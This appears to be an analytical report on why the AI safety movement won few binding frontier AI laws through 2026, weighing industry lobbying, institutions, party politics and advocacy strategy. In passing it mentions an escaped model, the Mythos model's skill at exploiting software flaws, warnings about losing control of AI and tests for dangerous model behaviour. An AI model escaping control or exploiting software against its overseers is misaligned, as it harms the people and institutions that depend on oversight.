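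The companies also don't all want the same thing. Anthropic, which outspends OpenAI, lobbies for AI safety standards and export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). This contradicts the claim by Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, reported by Infobae, that all the money is on the side of no regulation. The Campaign Legal Center makes a similar mistake when it adds up more than $180 million in political donations from "Big AI", since Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future funded opposite sides.

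### Whether the spending changed policy

For industry money to explain the shortfall, companies must not only have a spending advantage but also be using it mainly to prevent binding rules, and officials must be rejecting rules they would otherwise have adopted. The claim about officials is much harder to support. Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", but they counted lobbyists and didn't trace how any decision was made.

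The same figures suggest another reading, that the prospect of regulation caused the lobbying. The number of AI lobbyists stayed at about 1,300 from 2020 to 2022 and began to climb in 2023, when politicians started to talk seriously about regulation. Companies hire lobbyists when they feel threatened, so heavy lobbying and a lack of laws would appear together even if the lobbyists achieved nothing.

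The industry also lost the fight it cared about most, over its request that Congress block state AI laws. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the industry lost resoundingly. But she thinks lobbying is the reason Washington has relied on soft signals to companies instead of enforceable rules, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). The two claims are compatible if money is more effective at preventing new laws than at removing existing ones. That would also fit the finding by Baumgartner and colleagues that resources were a weak predictor of who won and that defenders of existing policy had the advantage.

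The EU is a problem for this argument because its AI Act turned out stricter than any American law despite heavy industry lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, found that industry accounted for the large majority of senior European Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023, during the final negotiations over the Act. In Britain, AI companies have also met ministers far more often than ControlAI has, but the government has passed no comparable law. Meeting counts measure access to officials, but these two cases suggest that they are a poor guide to the laws that result.

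Some people who fear the companies' influence think it can be reversed. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. It includes company influence but rates it as reversible, unlike the release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

### Who gets their way in American politics

The best-known evidence that money controls US federal policy is *Testing Theories of American Politics*, which Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published in 2014. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in federal policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. They then compared these outcomes with the wishes of middle-income Americans, Americans at the 90th percentile of income, and organised interest groups.

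Gilens and Page found that the government adopted a policy change about 18 percent of the time when one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45 percent of the time when four in five did. Business groups also had a clear effect. Once Gilens and Page accounted for business groups and the views of the affluent, the views of people on middle incomes had almost no influence of their own.

Critics have disputed that last step. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien pointed out in 2017 that the middle and the rich agreed on about nine in ten of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more often, 53 percent of the time against 47 percent for the middle. Omar Bashir showed that the statistical model explains only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes and tends to understate the middle's influence because the two groups' opinions are so similar. Peter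 Enns made the related point that because the middle usually agrees with the rich, it usually gets what it wants whichever group the government listens to. The study also measured the rich at the 90th percentile of income, roughly $146,000 in 2012, so it provides little evidence about billionaires.

A less disputed finding is that even when 80 percent of the public wanted a policy change, it happened only about 43 percent of the time. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed progress. Based on the historical record, that level of support gives such rules somewhat less than even odds of becoming law within four years, before accounting for AI companies' spending.

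The political scientist Pepper Culpepper offers a better account of when business wins. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he compared fights over corporate takeovers in several countries and argued that managers usually win when voters aren't paying attention. On these issues, politicians rely on companies for expertise, and experts settle the details in committees that few journalists cover. When voters start paying attention, politicians begin to fear them more than they need the companies' help.

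This fits much of the AI record. Few people knew about the moratorium on state AI laws when it passed the House, and it collapsed in the Senate once governors, parents and talk-show hosts had heard of it. It also suggests why the movement's state laws passed but were weakened so much beforehand. The public can be vocal about AI in general and have no opinion on whether a developer must report an escaped model that hurt nobody. California and New York settled such details in negotiations that few voters followed.

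Culpepper's theory is easy to fit to a result afterwards, though. Almost any topic gets more attention from some people than from others, so a defender of the theory can usually find a reason to call a particular defeat quiet. The theory explains an outcome only if somebody measures attention before the outcome is known.

### The order Trump held back

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This alarmed federal officials, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). They drafted an executive order that would let developers give national security agencies access to their most advanced models for up to 90 days before release. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May with AI executives present.

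Trump called off the signing of his AI executive order only hours beforehand. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks had spoken to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Sacks had left his official post in March but still attended briefings on the order. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Politico story that Sacks told Trump voluntary vetting would turn into licensing in practice, and that a later administration could easily make the vetting compulsory.

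Musk denied the story and wrote that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. It is also uncertain who called the order "just something doomers wanted", one of the most quoted details. Axios attributed the remark to an unnamed source, while *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes it to Sacks.

Opponents of the order almost certainly reached the president, but it is less clear that they changed his mind. Trump said publicly that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, and the same unnamed source said the main reason was that he "just hates regulation". Semafor reported that the push succeeded because it appealed to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Agencies were also quarrelling over who should run the tests. Kahn reports that the Commerce Department wanted to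 keep its role and that the intelligence agencies wanted it too.

Twelve days later Trump signed a nearly identical order, with the maximum review period cut from 90 days to 30. Lennett found that the May draft had already ruled out any licensing requirement, so the callers hadn't stopped a compulsory scheme. Officials had considered mandatory approval earlier, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the National Security Agency decide which models qualify, based on their hacking abilities. The administration had finished the testing framework by 3 August, but the official who confirmed this to CBS News wouldn't say what was in it (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

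If the callers did cause the change, they won a 12-day delay and shortened a non-binding limit by 60 days, which is real influence over a small matter. That influence came from personal access to the president, which a company can't get simply by hiring more lobbyists and which the quarterly spending figures don't measure.

The case also suggests that the industry does not act as one bloc. In late 2025 the Republican senator Thom Tillis told Quartz (2025) that "AI is sort of operating as one", but by the following May, Anthropic and OpenAI supported the order that Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly opposed. On the day Trump signed it, OpenAI went further and called for compulsory testing before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The article notes that such a rule would favour large companies with money to spare.

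Trump was also under pressure from the other direction. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, had signed a letter that week asking the president to test and approve powerful models before release. The day after the cancellation, the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 79 percent of Republican voters supported government testing. The letter, the poll and officials' continuing worry about Mythos may each have helped to bring the order back, but nobody has reported what made Trump sign it.

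### Why Congress favours whoever wants no change

A federal bill normally has to pass a committee and a floor vote in each chamber and then avoid a veto, so opponents can stop it by winning at any one of these five steps. If the bill had a 70 percent chance at each step, and the steps were independent, it would become law about 17 percent of the time. The Senate floor is usually the hardest step, because ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 senators. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

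Congressional committees are another obstacle. AI touches commerce, security, labour and the courts, and each committee protects its own jurisdiction. House committee leaders, for example, have lobbied against a select panel on AI. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI, lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Lau and colleagues report that Schumer hasn't said whether he wants a joint committee.

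These rules have hurt the movement's opponents too. The backers of the 2025 moratorium put it in a budget bill to avoid needing 60 votes. That forced them to tie it to broadband grants, which contributed to its defeat.

The Senate's 60-vote rule can affect a bill before any vote, because sponsors plan for it from the start. No filibuster has stopped the FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill on frontier models, since it hasn't reached the Senate. But a bill that needs senators from both parties has to offer each side something, and most Republican leaders have wanted preemption in return for safety rules. The 60-vote rule therefore helps to explain why the federal offers have included a condition that many advocates wouldn't accept.

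Comparison with other governments is a stronger objection to the institutional explanation. A British government with a majority in the Commons faces few institutional obstacles, yet Britain still has no AI bill. The European Union needs agreement from its Parliament and from a large majority of 27 national governments, yet it passed the strictest AI law. Institutional obstacles make a law less likely when politicians are divided or indifferent, but they don't explain why a government that could act chooses not to.

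### What changed with the 2024 election

The partisan explanation is strongest for the executive branch. Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. Trump rescinded it and within days signed another order to undo the rules made under it (PRIA, *U.S. Ditches AI Rules to Stay Ahead in Tech Race*, 2025). His administration then spent more than a year trying to remove state AI laws. In September 2026, Vice President Vance was still praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

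A Democratic president would probably have kept Biden's order, and advocates would have had allies in the White House instead of people who call them doomers, but they might still not have had a law. Congress passed no law on frontier models while Biden was in office. Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, and Hochul, who cut down the RAISE Act, are both Democrats, and Britain's Labour government dropped its promised bill.

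Republicans haven't all been hostile either. Blackburn and Hawley fought the moratorium, and Obernolte co-wrote the FRONTIER Act. Of the 260 state legislators who signed a letter against a federal ban on state AI laws, 130 were Republicans and 129 were Democrats, according to Longterm Wiki. Quartz reported that Trump's December 2025 order against state laws also divided Republicans in Congress. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1, and the Illinois House passed SB 315 with no votes against. If party were the main cause, these votes would have split along party lines.

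The Trump administration's position has also shifted. Its June order brought back government testing of models before release, though only for companies that volunteer. It also used export controls to suspend Anthropic's models, which was more coercive than anything Biden's officials did to an AI company. Semafor reported that the White House had given OpenAI permission to seek state regulations, despite having threatened states that passed regulations it didn't want. If that is right, the administration objected less to the rules themselves than to who was asking for them.

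The election explains well why Biden's order was lost and why there is a federal campaign against state laws. It explains much less well why neither party has passed a federal frontier AI law, or why Democratic governors weakened the state ones they signed.

### Predictions for 2027

The new Congress will test all of these explanations. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. In the House, Democrats can lose 41 of their own members and still pass a bill. In the Senate, they need four Republicans to end debate, unless they abolish the 60-vote rule, which they could do by a simple majority. If Trump vetoes a bill, they need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

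| Explanation | What it predicts by the end of 2027 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Industry money | House Democrats stall or weaken binding rules that they have the votes to pass, and members who received industry money are the likeliest to defect | The House passes mandatory testing despite opposition from the biggest spenders, such as Meta and Alphabet |
| Quiet politics | While AI stays in the news, companies lose the public votes but win exemptions and narrow definitions; if attention fades, the bills stall | Strict definitions survive the drafting stage, or companies win a vote that the public is watching |
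| Institutions | The House passes a frontier bill and the Senate or the president stops it; anything that becomes law is part of a defence or spending bill; preemption fails too | A separate law on frontier models passes both chambers and takes effect |
| Party politics | Nearly all Democrats vote for a frontier bill and nearly all Republicans against, and Trump vetoes it if it reaches him | Both parties split, or Trump signs the bill |

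Some results would fit more than one row. A bill that passes the House and dies in the Senate, for example, would fit both the institutional and partisan explanations. How senators voted would help to separate them. If 56 Democrats and two or three Republicans vote to end debate, the bill has failed because of a rule that requires more than a majority. If several Democrats vote no, especially ones who received large donations from the industry, money becomes a more likely cause. A bill that never leaves a Democratic-controlled committee would count most against the partisan explanation, because Republicans couldn't have stopped it there.

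In 2027, congressional committees can investigate companies and subpoena their executives without a new law or the president's consent, and incoming Democratic chairs have promised to do so. If institutions are the main obstacle, we should expect Congress to hold many hearings but pass few laws.

The states will provide a cleaner test of the partisan explanation. Democrats won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. In these states, neither a 60-vote Senate threshold nor a Republican governor can block a bill. If party politics held the movement back, several of these states should pass frontier AI laws in 2027, and their governors should sign them without removing the parts that companies dislike most.

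## The movement's own strategy as an explanation

Many in the movement blame what it failed to get on its own choices about how many people to send to Washington, what those people should say and whom to campaign with. Advocates controlled these choices, but not who won the 2024 election or how the Senate works. The critics disagree about which choices were wrong, and some propose opposite remedies.

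| Complaint | Proposed remedy | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little advocacy | Move money and staff from research to lobbying | Officials act once advocates have reached them | Well-informed officials still do nothing |
| Too timid | Tell officials plainly about extinction and how to prevent it | Blunt groups get more than guarded ones | Guarded groups get laws while blunt ones get signatures |
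| Too accommodating | Stop weakening bills and campaign for a pause | Opponents fight a weakened bill as hard as the original | Concessions win over someone whose consent the bill needs |
| Too populist | Rely on experts and small groups with a clear constituency | Mass campaigns win laws unrelated to catastrophic risk, or split the parties | Mass pressure produces frontier laws that both parties support |
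| Too narrow | Join forces with parents, workers and opponents of data centres | These allies help to pass frontier laws | The allies win their own demands and stop there |

People in the field were criticizing the movement's strategy before most of its defeats. *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* draws on interviews with 17 of them in 2024. Nine thought the movement relied too heavily on theoretical arguments, and six thought it communicated badly with the wider world. Four complained about extreme voices, three about closeness to the AI companies, and three about a long neglect of the public and of policy. The interviews were informal, and nobody was asked whether they agreed with points others had raised, so each number counts only the people who raised that point themselves. One reader noticed that the complaints fell into two groups, each apparently aimed at the people making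 the other. Another reader defended the neglect of policy, arguing that the first safety researchers had so little political skill that they might have made things worse.

### Researchers and advocates

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), thinks the movement has enough policy ideas and lacks political will. In the summer of 2026, before the Hugging Face attack became public, he argued that between 100 and 1,000 people decide how seriously governments take AI. In his experience, most of them have never had a real conversation about losing control of AI. He counted 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed that danger or human-level AI, and roughly three who had introduced serious bills.

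A single meeting won't change much, Segerie adds. In an experiment by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of public opinion to about the 53rd percentile. Segerie regards this as the best persuasion method anyone has tested. He therefore thinks officials need to hear the same warning from several independent people, and that funders make a mistake when they turn down a group because another already covers the same institution.

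Jason Green-Lowe estimated the shortage of advocates in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of essays. He ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that wanted licences for frontier models. From public websites and LinkedIn pages, he counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on American AI governance and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He argues that research changes policy mostly by making advocates more effective, so an extra researcher adds little when few advocates can use the work. Some researchers also brief officials, but he estimates that counting that time as advocacy would still leave almost three researchers for every advocate. About 73 researchers would have to become advocates to make the numbers equal.

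Spending is even more lopsided. A former member of CAIP's staff guessed that direct advocacy received about $20 million of the roughly $800 million spent on AI safety each year, or 2.5 percent. The true share could be anywhere from 1 to 15 percent, because funders don't disclose every grant.

CAIP ran out of money and closed in 2025. In two years it held 406 meetings with congressional staff, and three offices accepted its edits to draft bills. The former staff member admits that nobody really knows what the work achieved, and that CAIP hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and lost two founding employees to disagreements over direction. Several people who knew the funders said these problems mattered more than any objection to advocacy.

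By the same account, funders worried that a weak group might use up the little time congressional staff have for AI, leaving less for a better one. They also worried that advocacy can do lasting harm, by making the issue partisan or locking in a bad law, whereas failed research usually wastes only the researcher's effort. US tax law discourages some donors too, because gifts to lobbying nonprofits aren't deductible and many foundations can't make them. Green-Lowe puts more of the blame on the grantmakers, who in his view are mostly academic researchers and judge proposals too informally.

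CAIP's closure is weak evidence of a bias against advocacy, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported it more than once and other funders at least considered it. The staffing ratio is better evidence, but it doesn't show that more advocates would have led to more laws. The money that arrived in 2026 offers a partial test. Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June, four times the estimated yearly total for direct advocacy, but Congress still passed nothing on frontier models. Segerie's answer is that election spending targets voters and rarely reaches the few hundred people he has in mind.

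Ted Lieu is a harder case for Segerie. Lieu had already signed a statement on extinction risk when he questioned the need for legislation in 2024, so he didn't lack information. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, has also observed that many officials abroad have heard about superhuman AI and dismiss it as an American obsession. Segerie takes this as a reason to send advocates with no ties to American companies. That may be right, but it means the problem is partly trust, which more meetings won't necessarily fix.

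### Candour about extinction

Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI thinks the movement's main fault is that it avoids telling politicians about extinction and the policies that would prevent it. He describes a habit he calls "the Spectre", in which people in AI safety keep finding sophisticated reasons to do something else, such as write a technical report or campaign on a more respectable risk. In his view, each alternative is defensible on its own, but together they have left the public and officials ten years behind. In his experience, getting politicians' attention and explaining the danger is harder than persuading them afterwards.

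Segerie's admission that his own organization, CeSIA, had the habit is good evidence that it exists. CeSIA removed the page about risks from its website to look more like an established institution. It also nearly signed a joint submission from about ten groups to an international consultation. Most of the groups take catastrophic risk seriously, but the text named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because its writers feared that officials would stop reading. CeSIA asked them to name the risks, and when they didn't, it sent its own submission.

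It is much less clear that the silence has kept the movement from getting laws passed. Alfour's evidence is ControlAI's list of supporters in the British Parliament, and a critic tested it by searching for what five randomly chosen MPs on the list had said about AI. The critic found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence. Five is a tiny sample, but the search checks whether supporters speak about the issue, which a count of signatures does not. Lake's speech also relied heavily on experiments by Apollo, a research group that tests models for dangerous behaviour, so the technical work that Alfour sees as a diversion gave a politician material for his speech.

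Groups that talked mostly about disclosure helped to pass laws in three states, while the British government rejected the bill that ControlAI drafted. This comparison is unfair to ControlAI, since a worldwide ban would be harder to win than a disclosure rule however anyone argued for it. Alfour also has a moral reason for candour, which doesn't depend on whether candour gets laws passed. He thinks it is dishonest for people who believe in a risk of extinction to brief officials on AI without mentioning it.

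ControlAI hasn't always followed this rule. It started with short campaigns, including one against deepfakes, partly to start bringing in funding. Groups with less secure funding may be guarded for similar reasons. If so, the complaints about timidity and about funders overlap.

### What concessions bought

Some activists think advocates conceded too much. They argue that SB 1047 was moderate from the start, and that the companies fought it anyway until Governor Newsom vetoed it. If the industry won't accept even a bill like that, they say, advocates gain nothing by being moderate and should demand a pause. That demand might at least make smaller measures look reasonable.

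The record doesn't support the activists' claim that concessions achieved nothing. Anthropic gave SB 1047 cautious support after Scott Wiener amended it, and Newsom signed the much weaker SB 53. But New York does fit their argument, because legislators weakened the RAISE Act before they voted on it and Governor Hochul then weakened it again.

The difference seems to be who received the concession. Wiener's changes in 2024 answered industry's objections rather than Newsom's, whereas SB 53 followed the advice of Newsom's own experts, which he could hardly reject. New York's legislators made their cuts early, so they could not use them to bargain with Hochul later. An advocate could reasonably conclude that concessions can help but are better held back until the governor is negotiating.

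### A bigger movement or a smaller one

Anton Leicht has argued against both the movement's old strategy and its most popular replacement. In his early-2025 essay, he explained why neutral expertise had stopped working. In 2023 politicians knew they didn't understand AI, so the experts who explained it to them could also influence their views on policy. Two years later politicians believed they understood it, and an aide could find out with one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. Safety policy had no voters who put it first, no party that had adopted it, and few measures modest enough to pass unnoticed.

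He advised advocates to save their political capital and avoid "poisoned wins", including new state laws and alliances with environmentalists or threatened workers. His advice on state laws now looks mistaken. He doubted that they could do much to change what the big developers do, but the three frontier laws have become a rough national standard and a model for federal bills. His point about experts has held up better, except in Britain, where the AI Security Institute's letter apparently helped change Andy Burnham's position, perhaps because it came from people who worked for him and couldn't be called lobbyists.

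That September, as other advocates were turning to the public, Leicht argued against following them in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He starts from the claim that nobody can steer a mass movement. He argues that people join for a simple demand and treat any change to it as betrayal, while the right demands in AI keep changing with the technology. His example is a movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, which would now be asking for something unworkable. The example is fair, because PauseAI drew its line almost exactly there. But a ban on superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute proposed a month later, doesn't go out of date in the same way, although somebody would still have to define superintelligence.

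Leicht adds that AI campaigners have no public measure of whether the risk is falling. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths, which lets them move from seat belts to speed limits without losing their purpose. He expects a large AI movement without such a measure to drift towards whatever its members already care about, such as jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies. It would then ask for laws that do nothing about catastrophic risk, and politicians could satisfy it by passing them and truthfully say that they had regulated AI.

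Polarisation worries people on both sides of this debate. Leicht expects a populist campaign to make AI policy more chaotic, and Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that AI must not become a partisan issue as climate change has in America. Legislators in Illinois and in the new House caucus haven't so far divided along party lines, but that is little evidence of the effect a mass movement would have, because there isn't yet one devoted to AI safety.

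Leicht also fears that organised support would discredit genuine support. A senator who gets thousands of calls takes them as a sign of what many other voters think, but they lose that meaning if a wealthy funder arranged them. He believes the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 because opposition to it was clearly genuine. But ARI had gathered petitions and organised coalitions before that vote, and senators still listened. Leicht explains this by saying that Steve Bannon's campaign was much larger than anything PauseAI contributed. This suggests that some organising is harmless if enough people already care.

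He would instead have small groups speak for particular constituencies, as Encode does for young people. He also wants to protect the movement's credibility among experts, which seems to conflict with his earlier claim that expertise no longer moves politicians. The two are compatible if credibility gets politicians to listen to advocates but doesn't change how they vote, though in that case protecting it is a weak strategy.

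Transformer made the opposite case in the spring of 2026. The protest outside Anthropic that March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, nearly all white and mostly men, although a survey had found women more than twice as worried about AI as men. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said that AI safety will never match the industry's money unless it allies with people who have power of their own. A new coalition in Pittsburgh is trying this on a small scale and has signed up two unions with about 1,000 members each.

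Leicht argues that in a broad coalition, other members' concerns would push catastrophic risk out of the final bill. Transformer replies that the public already ranks catastrophic risk last, so it may have to be paired with other concerns to get into a bill at all. The RAISE Act partly supports both views, because the parents' letter to Hochul may have helped save the bill, but the bill still lost its ban on dangerous releases.

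A broader movement also has less control over its speakers. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to reach ordinary people, and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Transformer nevertheless makes the plausible but untested suggestion that organising prevents violence by giving angry people something useful to do, and points out that climate activism grew without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives.

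### Evidence from other movements

Protests are largest where people already agree with them, so comparing places with and without protests can't show what the protests caused. Some economists get around this by using unexpected rain, which keeps people at home more or less at random. If places where it rained on the day of a protest later vote differently from places where it didn't, protest turnout is a likely reason.

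In *Do protests work*, Michael Dickens reviewed five studies that use weather in this way. Rain on the day of the conservative Tea Party protests in April 2009 lowered the Republican vote at a later election by about one percentage point. Rain that day didn't predict how the same places had voted in 2008, which makes it more credible that the protests caused the difference. Dickens excluded a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests from his estimate because it failed a similar check. Rain in the weeks before those protests often seemed to have an effect too.

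Dickens pooled three studies of peaceful protest and found a gain of about 1.6 points in vote share, though one of the studies, on the first Earth Day, measured attitudes instead of votes. He is 90 percent confident that protests work in some settings. When he added a study in which violent protests in the 1960s backfired, the estimate fell to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Dickens has donated to PauseAI US and says he would prefer to find that protests work.

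These results transfer poorly to AI, mainly because AI protests are so small. The Tea Party study implies about 13 extra votes per protester, and a study of the 2017 Women's March implies about three. At those rates, the 300 people who marched in London in February 2026 would produce between 900 and 3,900 extra votes across Britain, too few for any government to change its legislative programme.

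Sociologists have studied the guilt by association that Leicht worries about. They call the groups with the most extreme demands or tactics a movement's radical flank, which could either make moderates look sensible or discredit them. Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", found that the effect was helpful in the case of donations to seven civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970, according to NationofChange's *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it* (2022).

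Experiments partly support his view. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) had 2,772 people read about two groups in the animal rights or climate movement. They varied the first group's demands and tactics but gave everyone the same description of the second, moderate group. Average support for the moderate climate group was 73.2 when the other group used radical tactics and 69.3 when it didn't, a difference of about a seventh of a standard deviation.

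Radical tactics produced this gain, while radical demands had no clear effect on support for the moderates. This weakens the case for calling for a pause in order to make disclosure laws look mild. PauseAI doesn't allow its members to break the law, so it combines a radical demand with moderate tactics, and that combination did little to help other groups in the experiments. In the animal rights experiment, a radical demand also substantially reduced support for the group that made it. Legislators choosing between two bills may react differently from members of the public reading about two campaigns, but nobody seems to have tested this. Simpson and colleagues also warn that reading about both groups within minutes makes a favourable contrast more likely than in real life.

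Evidence from real protests is more mixed. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) examined whether coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, changed attitudes to the more moderate Fridays for Future. The study used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. In the short term, the coverage made news articles and comments at left-leaning outlets friendlier to the moderates, and comments at right-leaning outlets more hostile. Over longer periods the pattern disappeared. The hostile comments are a bigger concern for an AI safety movement that needs Republican votes than for a climate group that can rely on one party.

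In Britain, Just Stop Oil got far more press coverage than much larger climate groups. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that this coverage was mostly about disorder and crime, and that about a third of the Daily Mail's articles mentioning the group used the word "eco-zealot". Even so, the protests didn't turn the public against climate policy, and they made politicians take positions on new oil and gas licences. Their effect on support for the wider movement was unclear.

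A randomised trial helps to explain how both could happen. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from 2,573 British adults who each read a real news article about a disruptive protest, and 649 who read none. Those who read an article were more likely to name the environment as a top national problem and slightly more likely to support climate policies, but less likely to call themselves environmentalists. When the researchers asked twelve colleagues whether the effect on policy support or on identity mattered more, six leaned towards policy support, one chose identity and five couldn't say.

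The gain in attention is the most relevant finding for AI, because most Americans already favour regulation but few vote on it, so changing opinions further would help less. *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* found that German protests raised concern most when the public wasn't yet very aware of the problem, and Americans are already worried about AI.

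Leicht accepts that a radical flank can help moderates, but only if people can tell the two apart. Most people know that Greenpeace is not Just Stop Oil, but far fewer could distinguish PauseAI from ARI, and critics such as the Stanford Review present the whole field as one network with shared donors. His objection is therefore strongest for radical groups that share funders with the lobbyists, and much weaker for groups with independent funding.

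### Events that both sides claim

The security incidents of summer 2026 are mixed evidence for Segerie's argument that a crisis changes policy only if officials already understand what it means, and that a convincing warning probably wouldn't come in time. Executives and politicians reacted to the Hugging Face attack within weeks, which suggests that they needed less preparation than he thought. But by December no government had responded with a binding law on frontier models, as he would have predicted.

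In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had recommended a middle course. Whittlestone advised advocates to keep making the case, look for measures that honestly serve a government's other goals, and have proposals ready for the next surge of interest, which an AI incident might bring. This is roughly what happened in 2026, when Sobel's bill and the FRONTIER Act quickly followed the attack, helped by earlier work. Neither has become law, so preparation has sped up proposals more than it has changed the result.

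Leicht and the advocates of a broad movement are most sharply divided over the November votes on data centres. Transformer's side can say that a large constituency against the AI industry now exists and has beaten it almost everywhere, and Leicht's that this constituency asked for nothing that would make a model safer. Both are right about the votes. They disagree about whether the same people would support a frontier law if asked, which the votes didn't test.

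The fight over the June draft on preemption is similar. Leicht thinks the movement handled it badly, while people who distrust concessions can point to the better terms that followed. Refusing the draft will look like good bargaining if Congress passes a bill with those terms in 2027. If Congress passes no bill, or a worse one, the movement will have turned down the best offer it was going to get.

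Burnham's change of mind is Alfour's best evidence since ControlAI's first signatures. In its letter, the AI Security Institute warned Burnham directly about losing control of AI, but the civil servants who sent it had years of testing experience and a reputation for careful language. Advocates who prefer caution can argue that he believed the warning because of that reputation.
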